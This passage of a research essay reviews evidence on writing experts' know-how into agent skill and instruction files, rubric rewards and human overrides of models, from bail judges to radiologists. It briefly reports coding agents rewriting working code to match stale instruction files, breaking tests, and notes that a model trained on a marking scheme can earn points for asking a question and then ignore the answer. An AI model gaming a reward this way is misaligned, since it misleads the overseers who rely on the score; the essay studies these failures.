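| Rewritten, with lost items restored that no self-written skill contained | 34.5% |
| Rewritten, with all lost items restored | 35.8% |

This is the best evidence so far that the valuable part of an expert's file is what a model would not have thought to include. Marking those items in the original file, with a note telling the agent to follow them as written, raised the pass rate by 4.8 points. The first rewrite did about half the damage, and a company might easily ask a model to tidy up its handbook once, even though nobody would deliberately rewrite it thirty times without testing it. An item that a model leaves out of ten drafts may still be something it could have read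 about but didn't use, like the hydrologists' method.

### Stale instructions

Software projects often have a similar file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent loads at the start of every session. It lists things like the test command and the project's conventions. The benefit of these files is harder to find. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percent on average, and files written by models lowered it by 2 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was (p = 0.038). Both kinds made the agents run more tests and look at more files, and costs rose by more than 20 percent on average.

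These agents were from 2025, but *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* found no measurable benefit either. A likely reason is that an agent can learn most of what it needs from the code itself. The agents did follow the files, using a particular installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't.

That obedience becomes a problem when the file is out of date. Digital changed about half of XCON's rules every year and employed trained staff to do it. Instruction files seldom get that attention. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of 441 company projects in which 73.8 percent of such files had never changed after being added. When people do update them, they add new instructions and rarely delete old ones, according to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026).

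Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. The coding agents followed the file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex, OpenAI's agent, rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Xu and Wu think the agents favor the file because the harness presents it as an instruction and the code as information, which models learn to give less weight so that they don't obey commands hidden in documents.

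Adding one sentence that told the agents to follow the code when it disagreed with the file raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. But that instruction is right only if the file is outdated. When a team has just adopted a new convention, the file is correct and the code is old. And on a hospital ward, the record may contain nothing that contradicts an old note about which doctor wants to be called at night.

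The damage from an outdated instruction can also be invisible in the finished work. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) used three outdated instructions from real projects to test two models over 732 runs. One instruction named a test folder that had moved, and agents tried the old location in 78 of 80 runs. They nearly always fixed the bug they had been given, sometimes after a few wasted steps. No agent corrected the instruction file, and a manager who looked only at the finished work would have had no reason to correct it.

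### Experts who write the marking scheme

Models improve fastest at work that a computer can check, and developers have tried to get similar gains in other work by paying experts to write the checks. An expert describes a realistic task and then lists what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, with points for each item. A nurse might give five points for asking whether the family has noticed a change and subtract eight for telling a confused patient to wait until morning. A second model marks each answer against the list. The developer can use the total score to compare models, as with the laboratory tasks in LabBench, or as the reward in post-training.

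Each criterion resembles an expert system's rule, except that it judges an answer instead of producing one. This suits experts because, as the British developers at Expertech noticed, they generally find it easier to criticize than to invent. Writing the criteria in ordinary language also helps, because a nurse doesn't have to define "confused" for a program.

Omission is as much of a problem in marking schemes as it was in the interviews. An expert who leaves a decision out of an explanation will probably leave it out of a marking scheme too, and a model trained on that scheme gets no reward for making the decision well. As with the soybean rules, the weights can be wrong even when the items are right, because nurses may not know whether a question is worth five points or two. The scheme also rewards what an answer says, so a model can earn the points for asking about the family and then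 ignore the reply. Developers can catch some of these problems by showing experts high-scoring answers and asking what is wrong with them, as knowledge engineers did with test cases.

### Models that interview staff

A model could also do the knowledge engineer's job. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) had an agent question a company's employees to find out what a data table meant. The agent started near the bottom of the hierarchy, asked employees about gaps in its description of the table, scored the result, and then went to whoever they recommended. They report that it recovered the full knowledge in 94.9 percent of 864 runs.

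The same small model, GPT-4o mini, played both the interviewer and all of the employees, in invented companies of 20 to 200 people. The 94.9 percent means only that the final description mentioned every column of the table, and the agent had the column names from the start. When another model compared the descriptions with the originals, they scored 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness but 2.7 for coherence.

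The simulation suggests that an agent can piece together scattered facts. In about 70 percent of runs, it never spoke to the one employee who knew everything. But the simulated employees held their knowledge as written text and had no reason to withhold any of it, so the experiment left out most of what made elicitation hard. Zuin and colleagues have begun using the agent with real staff at Kunumi, where the researchers work. They mention better documentation but give no figures.

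A language model could still be a useful interviewer because it doesn't get tired or embarrassed. It could ask every plumber in a firm about every street, then ask a month later what had changed. But it couldn't ask about something like the blue widgets until somebody mentioned them, or notice what a plumber does with his hands.

### The copier technicians

Xerox had tried most of this by the 1990s. Julian Orr, an anthropologist who had worked as a technician, studied the people who repaired the company's copiers. Xerox gave them manuals with diagnostic procedures. The review *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* (2008) reports that only novices relied on these manuals and that other technicians used them as a last resort. Technicians diagnosed most faults by touch and sound. They also told one another "war stories" about strange faults, quick fixes and mistakes in the manuals.

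The procedures failed because they could cover only faults that their writers knew about. Copiers of that period were so complex that individual machines had their own quirks and, in Orr's words, "new failure modes appear continuously" (quoted in Books in Progress). A story recorded how someone had made sense of confusing symptoms, so a colleague who had heard it could recognize the fault when it recurred.

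Xerox researchers, including Daniel Bobrow, who had warned about unrealistic expectations for expert systems in 1986, set out to build one for the technicians' laptops. Whalen and Bobrow (2011) recall in *Communal knowledge sharing* that the technicians needed help only with problems that weren't in the manual, and were already inventing solutions and sharing them. So the team built Eureka, a database of tips that technicians wrote themselves, which opened in 1994. In a case from KMWorld's *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge*, technicians in São Paulo were about to replace a $40,000 machine when they found a tip from Canada about a 90-cent connector.

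Whalen and Bobrow, describing their own project, put the savings at more than $100 million over a dozen years. Xerox became a favorite success story in management writing, and Cox (2007) examines in *Reproducing Knowledge* how the technicians' story changed as others retold it. The total should be treated as a rough estimate, but the account of why people contributed is plausible. Each tip carried its author's name, and reputation turned out to be the strongest motive. People trusted the tips more than they would have trusted a verdict from headquarters because respected technicians had checked them.

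Eureka's tips also had expert readers. A technician at the machine could tell whether a noise was the one a tip described. Collins had argued that expert systems worked best for users who could fill the systems' gaps in this way, and the same is probably true of skill files. If an agent passes a tip to a technician, the technician can check the noise, but nobody does so if the agent orders the spare parts by itself.

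### Would workers share know-how that might replace them?

The evidence on whether practitioners will share their know-how is thin and mostly indirect. destinationCRM's *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips Globally* reports that French Xerox technicians were unwilling to share tips when a researcher asked them about it in 1992, because the company judged each district's performance against the others'. Yet they told one another war stories all the time. Competing laser builders had held back in a similar way. D'Agapeyeff, however, never met an expert who refused to help with an expert system, though he worked with volunteers.

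People seem to share more freely with colleagues who will give them credit than when sharing helps a rival. An agent that may take over part of the job is more like a rival. Eureka is weak evidence about sharing with such an agent, because it helped technicians do their work better and didn't replace them. Putting authors' names on skill files might preserve some of the motive to share, but reputation matters less to someone who expects to be laid off.

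A company can sometimes collect its workers' know-how without asking them for it. The software firm whose assistant learned from support chats already had the chats, so its best workers had no chance to hold anything back. This works only for jobs that leave such records. When a company does have to ask, it will struggle to tell whether it got everything, because a file that omits the decisive trick looks just like a complete one.

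Some know-how is also awkward to write down even when no job is at risk. The expert who quietly bent the £5,000 rule for small estates would be unwise to record that in a file his employer owns and an agent will apply to every estate.

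## When practitioners who overrule a model are right

Unwritten know-how can still influence a decision if a practitioner who has it can overrule the model. Overruling the model helps only if the practitioner knows something the model doesn't and uses it well. Researchers began comparing experts with formulas decades before language models existed, and the formulas usually did at least as well.

### Formulas and clinicians

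In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about 20 comparisons between clinicians' predictions and those made by formula. The predictions included which prisoners would succeed on parole and which psychiatric patients would improve after treatment. The clinicians weighed the facts in their heads, while the formulas were based on adding up points or on how similar people had fared. The formulas nearly always matched or beat the clinicians.

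Later studies mostly found the same. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled research on human health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5 percent of 136 studies favored the clinician. The exact share depends on how large a difference counts.

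The formulas often still depended on experts. In one early study of shock therapy, the "facts" that went into the equation were vague impressions of the kind psychiatrists form every day. The equation replaced only the psychiatrists' way of combining them. Reviewers have since concluded that people are good at gathering information and worse at combining it.

A person can beat a well-made formula only by knowing something that the formula doesn't take into account. Suppose 90 percent of prisoners with a certain record succeed on parole. Someone who knows only the record should predict success for all of them, and will be right 90 percent of the time. If they instead predict failure for a tenth of the prisoners, without knowing anything else about them, they will be right only 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

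Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, says that Meehl's result applies only when there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and people judge the predictions by their average accuracy. Predicting whether a hospital patient will get seriously worse by tomorrow meets these conditions quite well, but deciding what his nurse should do about it doesn't, because she has far more than two options.

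### The broken leg

Meehl described an obvious exception. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the movies tonight, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula. It leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, but anyone who sees the cast knows he is unlikely to go.

Most special facts are weaker evidence than a broken leg. If there are two possible outcomes and both kinds of error are equally bad, an override improves accuracy only when the formula is more likely to be wrong than right. If a formula is right 90 percent of the time, a fact justifies overriding it only if that fact is more than nine times as common when the formula is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg easily meets this standard, but the professor looking tired at lunch probably doesn't.

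People also tend to see too many broken legs. Suppose the formula makes 1,000 predictions and gets 900 right, and ten of its 100 errors involve a broken leg that a practitioner can see. If she overrides just those ten, 910 predictions will be right. But suppose she also overrides 40 other cases that only seem special. By chance, the formula will have been wrong in about four of them and right in the other 36, so the total falls to 878, which is below the formula's 900 even though she was right about every real broken leg.

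Almost every case has something unusual about it, so practitioners can easily find a reason to make an exception. They have a much harder time learning from bad exceptions. A manager who turns down an applicant, for example, never sees how that person would have done in the job.

### Hiring against the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2015) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. An early abstract of the paper reports that testing, introduced at 131 locations, increased the time new workers stayed by about 15 percent.

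Managers who overruled the test more often hired worse workers on average, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. They could talk to applicants and learn things the test didn't capture, but either that information didn't predict much or they let something else outweigh it, such as how much they liked someone. Some of their exceptions may still have been good ones, because the result is an average. Employers also want more than workers who stay, and a manager might knowingly have hired someone who was excellent but likely to leave.

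### Bail judges

In the United States, bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a program on past cases from New York City to predict who would get into trouble if released. In their simulation, following the program could have cut pretrial crime by up to 24.8 percent without jailing more people.

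Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a program to predict what the judges would decide. Following its predictions would have worked better than following the judges' actual decisions. The judges could see things in the courtroom that weren't in the data, but they lost more by being inconsistent than they gained from this extra information. The researchers concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were signal.

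The researchers built that program after those judges had made their decisions, so the judges were not overruling it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases in which judges had an algorithm's recommendation in front of them. The cases were decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the recommendation in 18 percent of cases, including more than half of those in which the algorithm recommended jail.

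A lenient judge will usually see more defendants miss court or get arrested again, which doesn't make the judge bad at predicting. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the results of judges who released nearly everyone.

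At the same release rates, the judges' overrides led to a 2.4 percentage point (15 percent) increase in the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Ten percent of the judges beat the algorithm and 90 percent did worse. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin to choose their overrides.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. They seemed to differ in how they used the rest of the file, such as notes on a defendant's mental health. To check this, Angelova and colleagues trained a program to imitate the judges using only the facts available to the algorithm. The good judges did better than their imitation, which suggests that they had useful information the algorithm lacked, while the others did worse than theirs.

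The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A nurse who overestimates danger because a patient died last week could be making the same mistake. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

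This is the best evidence that some practitioners can improve on an algorithm, but a court would find it hard to act on. The good judges had about as many years of experience as the others, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably.

Most of the private information in this study was also in writing. Judges usually made up their minds by reading a report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The algorithm used only some of the facts in that report. A language model could read all of it, so it might remove much of the good judges' advantage.

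### Adjusting sales forecasts

Many companies use a program to forecast sales, and then let planners change the forecasts. A planner might know that a supermarket is about to put the company's soup on special offer, which the program can't learn from past sales. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average.

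Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often did harm. This makes sense if planners made large changes when they had a definite reason, such as the special offer, and small ones when they just felt that a number looked wrong. Fildes and colleagues also found that raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it, and more often moved it in the wrong direction. The planners were apparently too optimistic, and could expect too much from a promotion even when their news about it was correct.

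In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) asked forecasters whether accuracy would suffer if they made half as many adjustments and spent the time chatting at the water cooler. They concluded that planners at the companies they studied made too many adjustments. A company could keep most of the benefit of adjustments by asking for a specific reason before accepting each one, although this would also block sound hunches that planners can't explain.

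### Radiologists and the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) controlled what information the experts had. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI program's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history (including the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and some with both. The program was an image classifier, not a language model, and its only input was the X-ray.

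The program was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved 18 percent closer to those predictions. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent. Confident predictions that nothing was wrong made the radiologists more accurate, but uncertain predictions made them less accurate.

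The radiologists did have useful information that was missing from the program's judgments. Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical formula to combine the radiologists' judgments with the program's, and measured the result by AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for ranking every sick patient above every healthy one. The program scored 0.85 alone and 0.88 with the radiologists' judgments added. But radiologists who combined the judgments themselves lost this gain. They gave the program too little weight and treated its judgments as independent of their own. If both judgments rely on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

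The researchers could not be certain which patients were ill, so they used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard. Those five had also seen the clinical history, which may have made the history look more useful than it was. The history was written down, but the program lacked it because of privacy rules and the difficulty of collecting it, so it was private information rather than undocumented expertise.

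The researchers concluded that a hospital should usually assign a case either to the program or to a radiologist working without it. Pranav Rajpurkar, who took part in the study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol similarly called for clearly separate roles for radiologists and AI in an editorial described in Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025). Better training might change the study's conclusion, because the study also found that many more cases would suit a radiologist with AI help if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

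### When a doctor is worried and can't say why

In the override studies, people could mostly name the private information that proved useful, but a worried practitioner often can't name a reason for the worry. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012), Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues tested whether such worries were informative. Doctors in Flanders saw 3,890 children who had recently become ill. At the end of each visit, they recorded whether their assessment suggested a serious illness and, separately, whether they felt that something was wrong even if they weren't sure why.

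The assessment was reassuring for 3,369 of the children. These are the results for that group:

| | Later in the hospital with a serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor had a gut feeling | 2 | 44 |
| Doctor had no gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

The gut feeling was 25.5 times as common among the children with a serious infection (2 of 6) as among the others (44 of 3,363). So it carried information that the doctors had missed in their own assessments. Because there were only six serious cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 82.

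An override can be worth making even when the person who makes it is probably mistaken. Serious infections were so rare that only about one in 23 of the children who worried their doctors turned out to be seriously ill. By the standard for the broken leg, the doctors should have ignored their worry because it was usually wrong, but that standard assumes both errors are equally bad. A second examination does little harm, but a child can die if a doctor misses meningitis.

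The doctors' gut feelings seem to have come largely from the parents. When parents thought the illness was different from any their child had had before, the odds that the doctor had a gut feeling were 36 times as high. The daughter who told the nurse that her father is never this quiet was making a similar comparison. However, the researchers had suggested to the doctors that such feelings might come from an unusually anxious mother, and this instruction may explain part of the link. Experienced doctors had gut feelings less often than junior doctors, and their feelings were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues think experienced doctors had absorbed the warning signs into their ordinary assessments.

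Later studies were less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* covered 8,394 children in England with coughs and other respiratory infections, assessed by 518 clinicians. A gut feeling made clinicians more likely to prescribe antibiotics or refer the child to a hospital. But once the researchers had accounted for other factors, it was not associated with whether the child came back to the doctor. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study in a hospital emergency department, found that a doctor's worry was of limited value, especially a junior doctor's, while a feeling that the child was fine was more useful.

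These studies used different patients and outcomes, so they don't refute the Flemish result. But they suggest that a gut feeling is often a summary of signs that somebody could record, such as pallor, drowsiness or a worried parent. A program given all those signs might gain little from being given the gut feeling too.

### Reading worry from the charts

Nurses can find it hard to get a doctor to act on a worry that they can't justify. But a worried nurse checks the patient more often, and the hospital's computer records the time of each check. A system called CONCERN uses these records to estimate the risk that a patient will get worse. For example, CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* reports that having a blood count from 2 a.m. was a strong warning sign, whatever the result.

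CONCERN produces a new risk score every hour, according to Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. It collects expertise without interviewing anyone. Nurses also write comments about their worries, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* notes that people rarely look at them. The nurse in the earlier example had only "I don't like the look of him" to set against a number, and CONCERN would have turned her extra checks into a number too.

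Researchers tested CONCERN in a year-long trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use it or continue as usual. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that patients on the units with CONCERN had a 35.6 percent lower risk of death and left the hospital 11.2 percent sooner.

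That is a remarkably large effect for a warning system, but the trial can't show how much of it came from the nurses' worry, because the units also got a new display and training in how to use it. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) tested nurses' worry separately. The study used records of 63,285 intensive care patients to try to predict, 12 hours ahead, which patients would die or have a cardiac arrest.

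| Information used | Share of these patients identified | Share of warnings that were correct | Combined score (F-measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard score from vital signs | 24% | 12% | 0.16 |
| How often nurses recorded observations | 23% | 19% | 0.19 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.25 |

How often the nurses checked a patient was about as informative as what they measured, and the two together were better than either. The comparison somewhat favors the combination because the standard score used a fixed cutoff, whereas Wan and colleagues trained the other two models on the hospital data. That training could account for part of the improvement. Frequent checks don't always come from a nurse's intuition, because a doctor may have ordered them or the patient may already have had alarming vital signs. Even the combined model missed nearly three-quarters of the patients who died or had a cardiac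 arrest.

### Doctors working with language models

Trials of doctors and language models have mostly used vignettes, or written descriptions of a patient. In a randomized trial published in Nature Medicine in 2025, Ethan Goh and colleagues had 92 doctors decide how to manage the patients in five vignettes. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it.

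In an earlier trial by Goh's group, 50 doctors diagnosed patients from vignettes. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Like the novices in the biology tests, the doctors with GPT-4 missed much of what it could offer, and on these cases their own input mostly added error.

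When a doctor and a model are tested on a vignette, they read the same page, so the doctor can't contribute any information the model lacks. The written summaries in the MYCIN evaluation had the same limitation. The GPT-4 trials are good evidence about whether doctors or models reason better from a written case, but they can't show what the doctor would have noticed in the room with the patient. A trial with a newer model couldn't either if it used the same kind of vignette.

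Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, worked with OpenAI on a tool that read clinicians' notes during patient visits and warned them of possible mistakes. The clinicians could ignore the warnings. Robert Korom and colleagues reported in 2025 on 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

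This arrangement let the clinicians use whatever they had seen and heard, and they did better with the model's help than without it. But no group of patients received the model's advice alone, so the study doesn't show whether the clinicians were right when they ignored a warning. The doctors who judged the errors worked from the written notes, so a clinician who ignored a warning for a good reason but didn't write it down would have seemed to have made a mistake.

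## How much weight an overseer should give a practitioner against a model

The doctor in charge has to decide whether to go to the ward before anyone knows whether the nurse or the risk score is right. The doctor can only ask how good the nurse's judgment is likely to be, what the nurse might know that isn't in the program, and whether that knowledge would change what to do.

### When intuition deserves trust

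Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often found a good plan without comparing it with any other. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army, and he remained sure he knew who would do well even after results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing.

Kahneman and Klein agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable signs of what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse's hunch about a sick infant can meet both conditions, but a trader's hunch about a share price can't, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

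Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. One early twentieth-century physician often suspected that certain patients were about to develop typhoid, and he was right. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease.

The same person can meet the conditions for one task and fail them for another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills but poor at spotting fraud. A ward nurse finds out within hours whether a patient got worse, but seldom learns how the patient is doing a year later.

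Researchers have little chance to learn how well they judge research ideas, since they rarely find out how the ideas they passed over would have worked. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) asked specialists which of two ideas had done better in tests. The majority vote of five specialists was right for 48.9 percent of 45 pairs, and an AI system was right for 64.4 percent. The difference is only seven pairs, but the specialists did no better than guessing.

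A practitioner's confidence is a poor guide to how much weight their judgment deserves, because people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. An overseer learns more by asking how often the practitioner has made this kind of judgment and seen the result. Such experience makes skill possible but doesn't guarantee it. Baseball scouts had plenty of chances to learn and still paid too much attention to how players looked.

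### Who counts as a practitioner?

In May 1986, rain brought radioactive caesium from Chernobyl down on the hills of northern and western Britain. Government scientists found lamb with 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. The caesium in a lamb's body halves about every 12 days, so on clean grass such a lamb would be under the limit in about a week. The government banned sales in the affected areas for three weeks. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, reports that the last restrictions ended 26 years later.

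The scientists had relied on studies of lowland clay, which binds caesium. The hills are mostly acid peat, where plants can keep absorbing it, so the lambs kept eating more caesium.

*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, draws on interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England. It describes an experiment in which scientists spread a mineral on hillside plots and fenced sheep in, to see whether the mineral would keep caesium out of them. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason. Officials also advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, which one farmer said would "be reduced to a desert in days". The farmers' expertise was "not codified anywhere", and they learned it by word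 of mouth and apprenticeship.

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, used this case to argue that experience makes someone an expert, with or without a certificate. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to the work itself, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss it well with the people who do it. A review in American Scientist describes interactional expertise as being able to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk". The farmers had contributory expertise in hill sheep, although none of them had a qualification in it.

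A head of nursing who last worked on a ward ten years ago can discuss a patient fluently but may know less about him than the night nurse does. A language model trained on a great deal of writing about nursing can also talk like a nurse, so when an overseer is choosing whom to consult, sounding like a practitioner is weak evidence of being able to do the work.

Contributory expertise has limits, too. Many of the farmers suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nuclear plant near their farms. Scientists answered that the ratio of two forms of caesium pointed clearly to Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of it came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site. The farmers were partly right, but they had relied on a map that showed the contamination clustering around Sellafield and on long experience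 of official secrecy about the plant, not on their knowledge of sheep.

An overseer should have given the farmers' views a lot of weight on fencing and much less on the source of the caesium. Their distrust was still a good reason to look for measurements from before Chernobyl, and it turned out that nobody had taken any on the high ground.

Collins and Evans also point out that only one side has to learn the other's language, and that side is then responsible for combining what both know. The farmers didn't need to study radiation chemistry if the scientists were willing to learn about hill farming. Relations improved when farmers helped the monitoring teams measure sheep and discussed the numbers with them. According to Nisbet, the farmers came to trust a local research institute whose scientists spoke plainly and were open about uncertainty.

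### A test for private information

An overseer with records of past cases can test whether practitioners know something a model doesn't. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) look for cases that are identical in all the data the model uses, so the model has to treat them alike. If the practitioner's judgments still predict which of these cases turn out badly, the practitioner must be using something that isn't in the data.

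Suppose a hospital finds ten pairs of patients with identical data. In each pair, one patient got worse and the other didn't, and the nurse had worried about only one of them. She worried about the right one in nine pairs. If she knew nothing extra, each pair would be like a coin toss. There are ten ways to get exactly nine right and one way to get all ten right, out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely results:

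chance of nine or more right = (10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 1.1%

Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, provided that nobody picked this nurse out of a hundred because of her good record.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. They compared doctors' decisions about whom to admit to the hospital with a standard risk score based on nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or had to return after going home.

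| Rule for admitting patients | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been more accurate than the doctors' decisions and caught nearly as many of the serious cases. But the researchers also found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 44 of these pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. The doctors had admitted the patient with the bad outcome in 42 of the 44. They clearly had useful information that the score lacked, even though using the score was arguably better overall.

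The result applies only to those nine facts. The score doesn't include whether a patient takes blood thinners, for example, which a language model might find by reading the whole chart. An overseer would have to repeat the test with the information available to the new model. A doctor's decision can also affect the outcome, because a patient already in the hospital can more easily get the urgent treatment that counted as a bad outcome. Other specialists usually decided whether to give that treatment, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

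Exact matches are also rare when the data include images or pages of notes. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead group cases that no model of a chosen type can usefully tell apart. In a chest X-ray task, they found that human judgment could improve the predictions for nearly 30 percent of patients, although the radiologists were no more accurate than the algorithms on average. Human judgment also added a good deal in cases where several models agreed. A simpler method is for an overseer to compare cases that received the same score from the model. This shows whether the practitioner adds anything to that model's answer, but not whether the model lacked the information or failed to use it.

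### Knowledge that changes nothing

A practitioner can pass this test and still not be worth consulting. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, point out that extra knowledge is useful only if it would change what someone does. The doctor should act when

risk > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a patient who is getting worse is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the doctor should visit when the risk is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent. Suppose the program puts the man's risk at 2 percent, and the nurse's record shows that her worry multiplies the odds of trouble by five. His risk is then about 9 percent, so the doctor should go. If an intensive care bed is worth using only for patients with a risk above 30 percent, the same worry isn't enough to move him there.

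Shah and colleagues tested this idea on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions. When a false alarm and a miss were equally bad, the readings that most improved a program's predictions also tended to improve the decisions. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, the same readings would never have changed the best decision for 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition.

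The same calculation can show which cases to review. When both kinds of error counted equally, the researchers chose a tenth of the X-rays for review by how much a radiologist was likely to improve the decision. This gained almost twice as much as choosing them by how much the radiologist was likely to improve the prediction. The advantage disappeared when readings could hardly ever change the decision. Each reading was judged against the majority view of the other four radiologists, so a radiologist who was right when all four were wrong would have been marked wrong.

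### The best weight for two estimates

Sometimes the overseer doesn't have to choose between the practitioner and the model, because the question has a numerical answer and the two can be averaged. Suppose a plumber and a program each estimate how many hours a job will take, and neither is too high or too low on average. If the overseer gives the plumber's estimate a weight of w, the combined estimate is

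w × plumber's estimate + (1 − w) × program's estimate

Let s_h be the spread (standard deviation) of the human's errors, s_m the spread of the model's errors, and r the correlation between them. When r is 1, the errors rise and fall exactly together, and when it is 0, they are uncorrelated. The combined estimate's error variance, or average squared error, is

w² s_h² + (1 − w)² s_m² + 2w(1 − w) r s_h s_m

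To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, set its derivative with respect to w to zero and solve:

w = (s_m² − r s_h s_m) ÷ (s_h² + s_m² − 2 r s_h s_m)

Say the program's errors have a spread of 1 hour and the plumber's a spread of 1.5 hours. The best weight then depends on how similar their errors are:

| Correlation of errors (r) | Plumber's weight | Fall in error variance compared with the program alone |
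|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 8% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0% |

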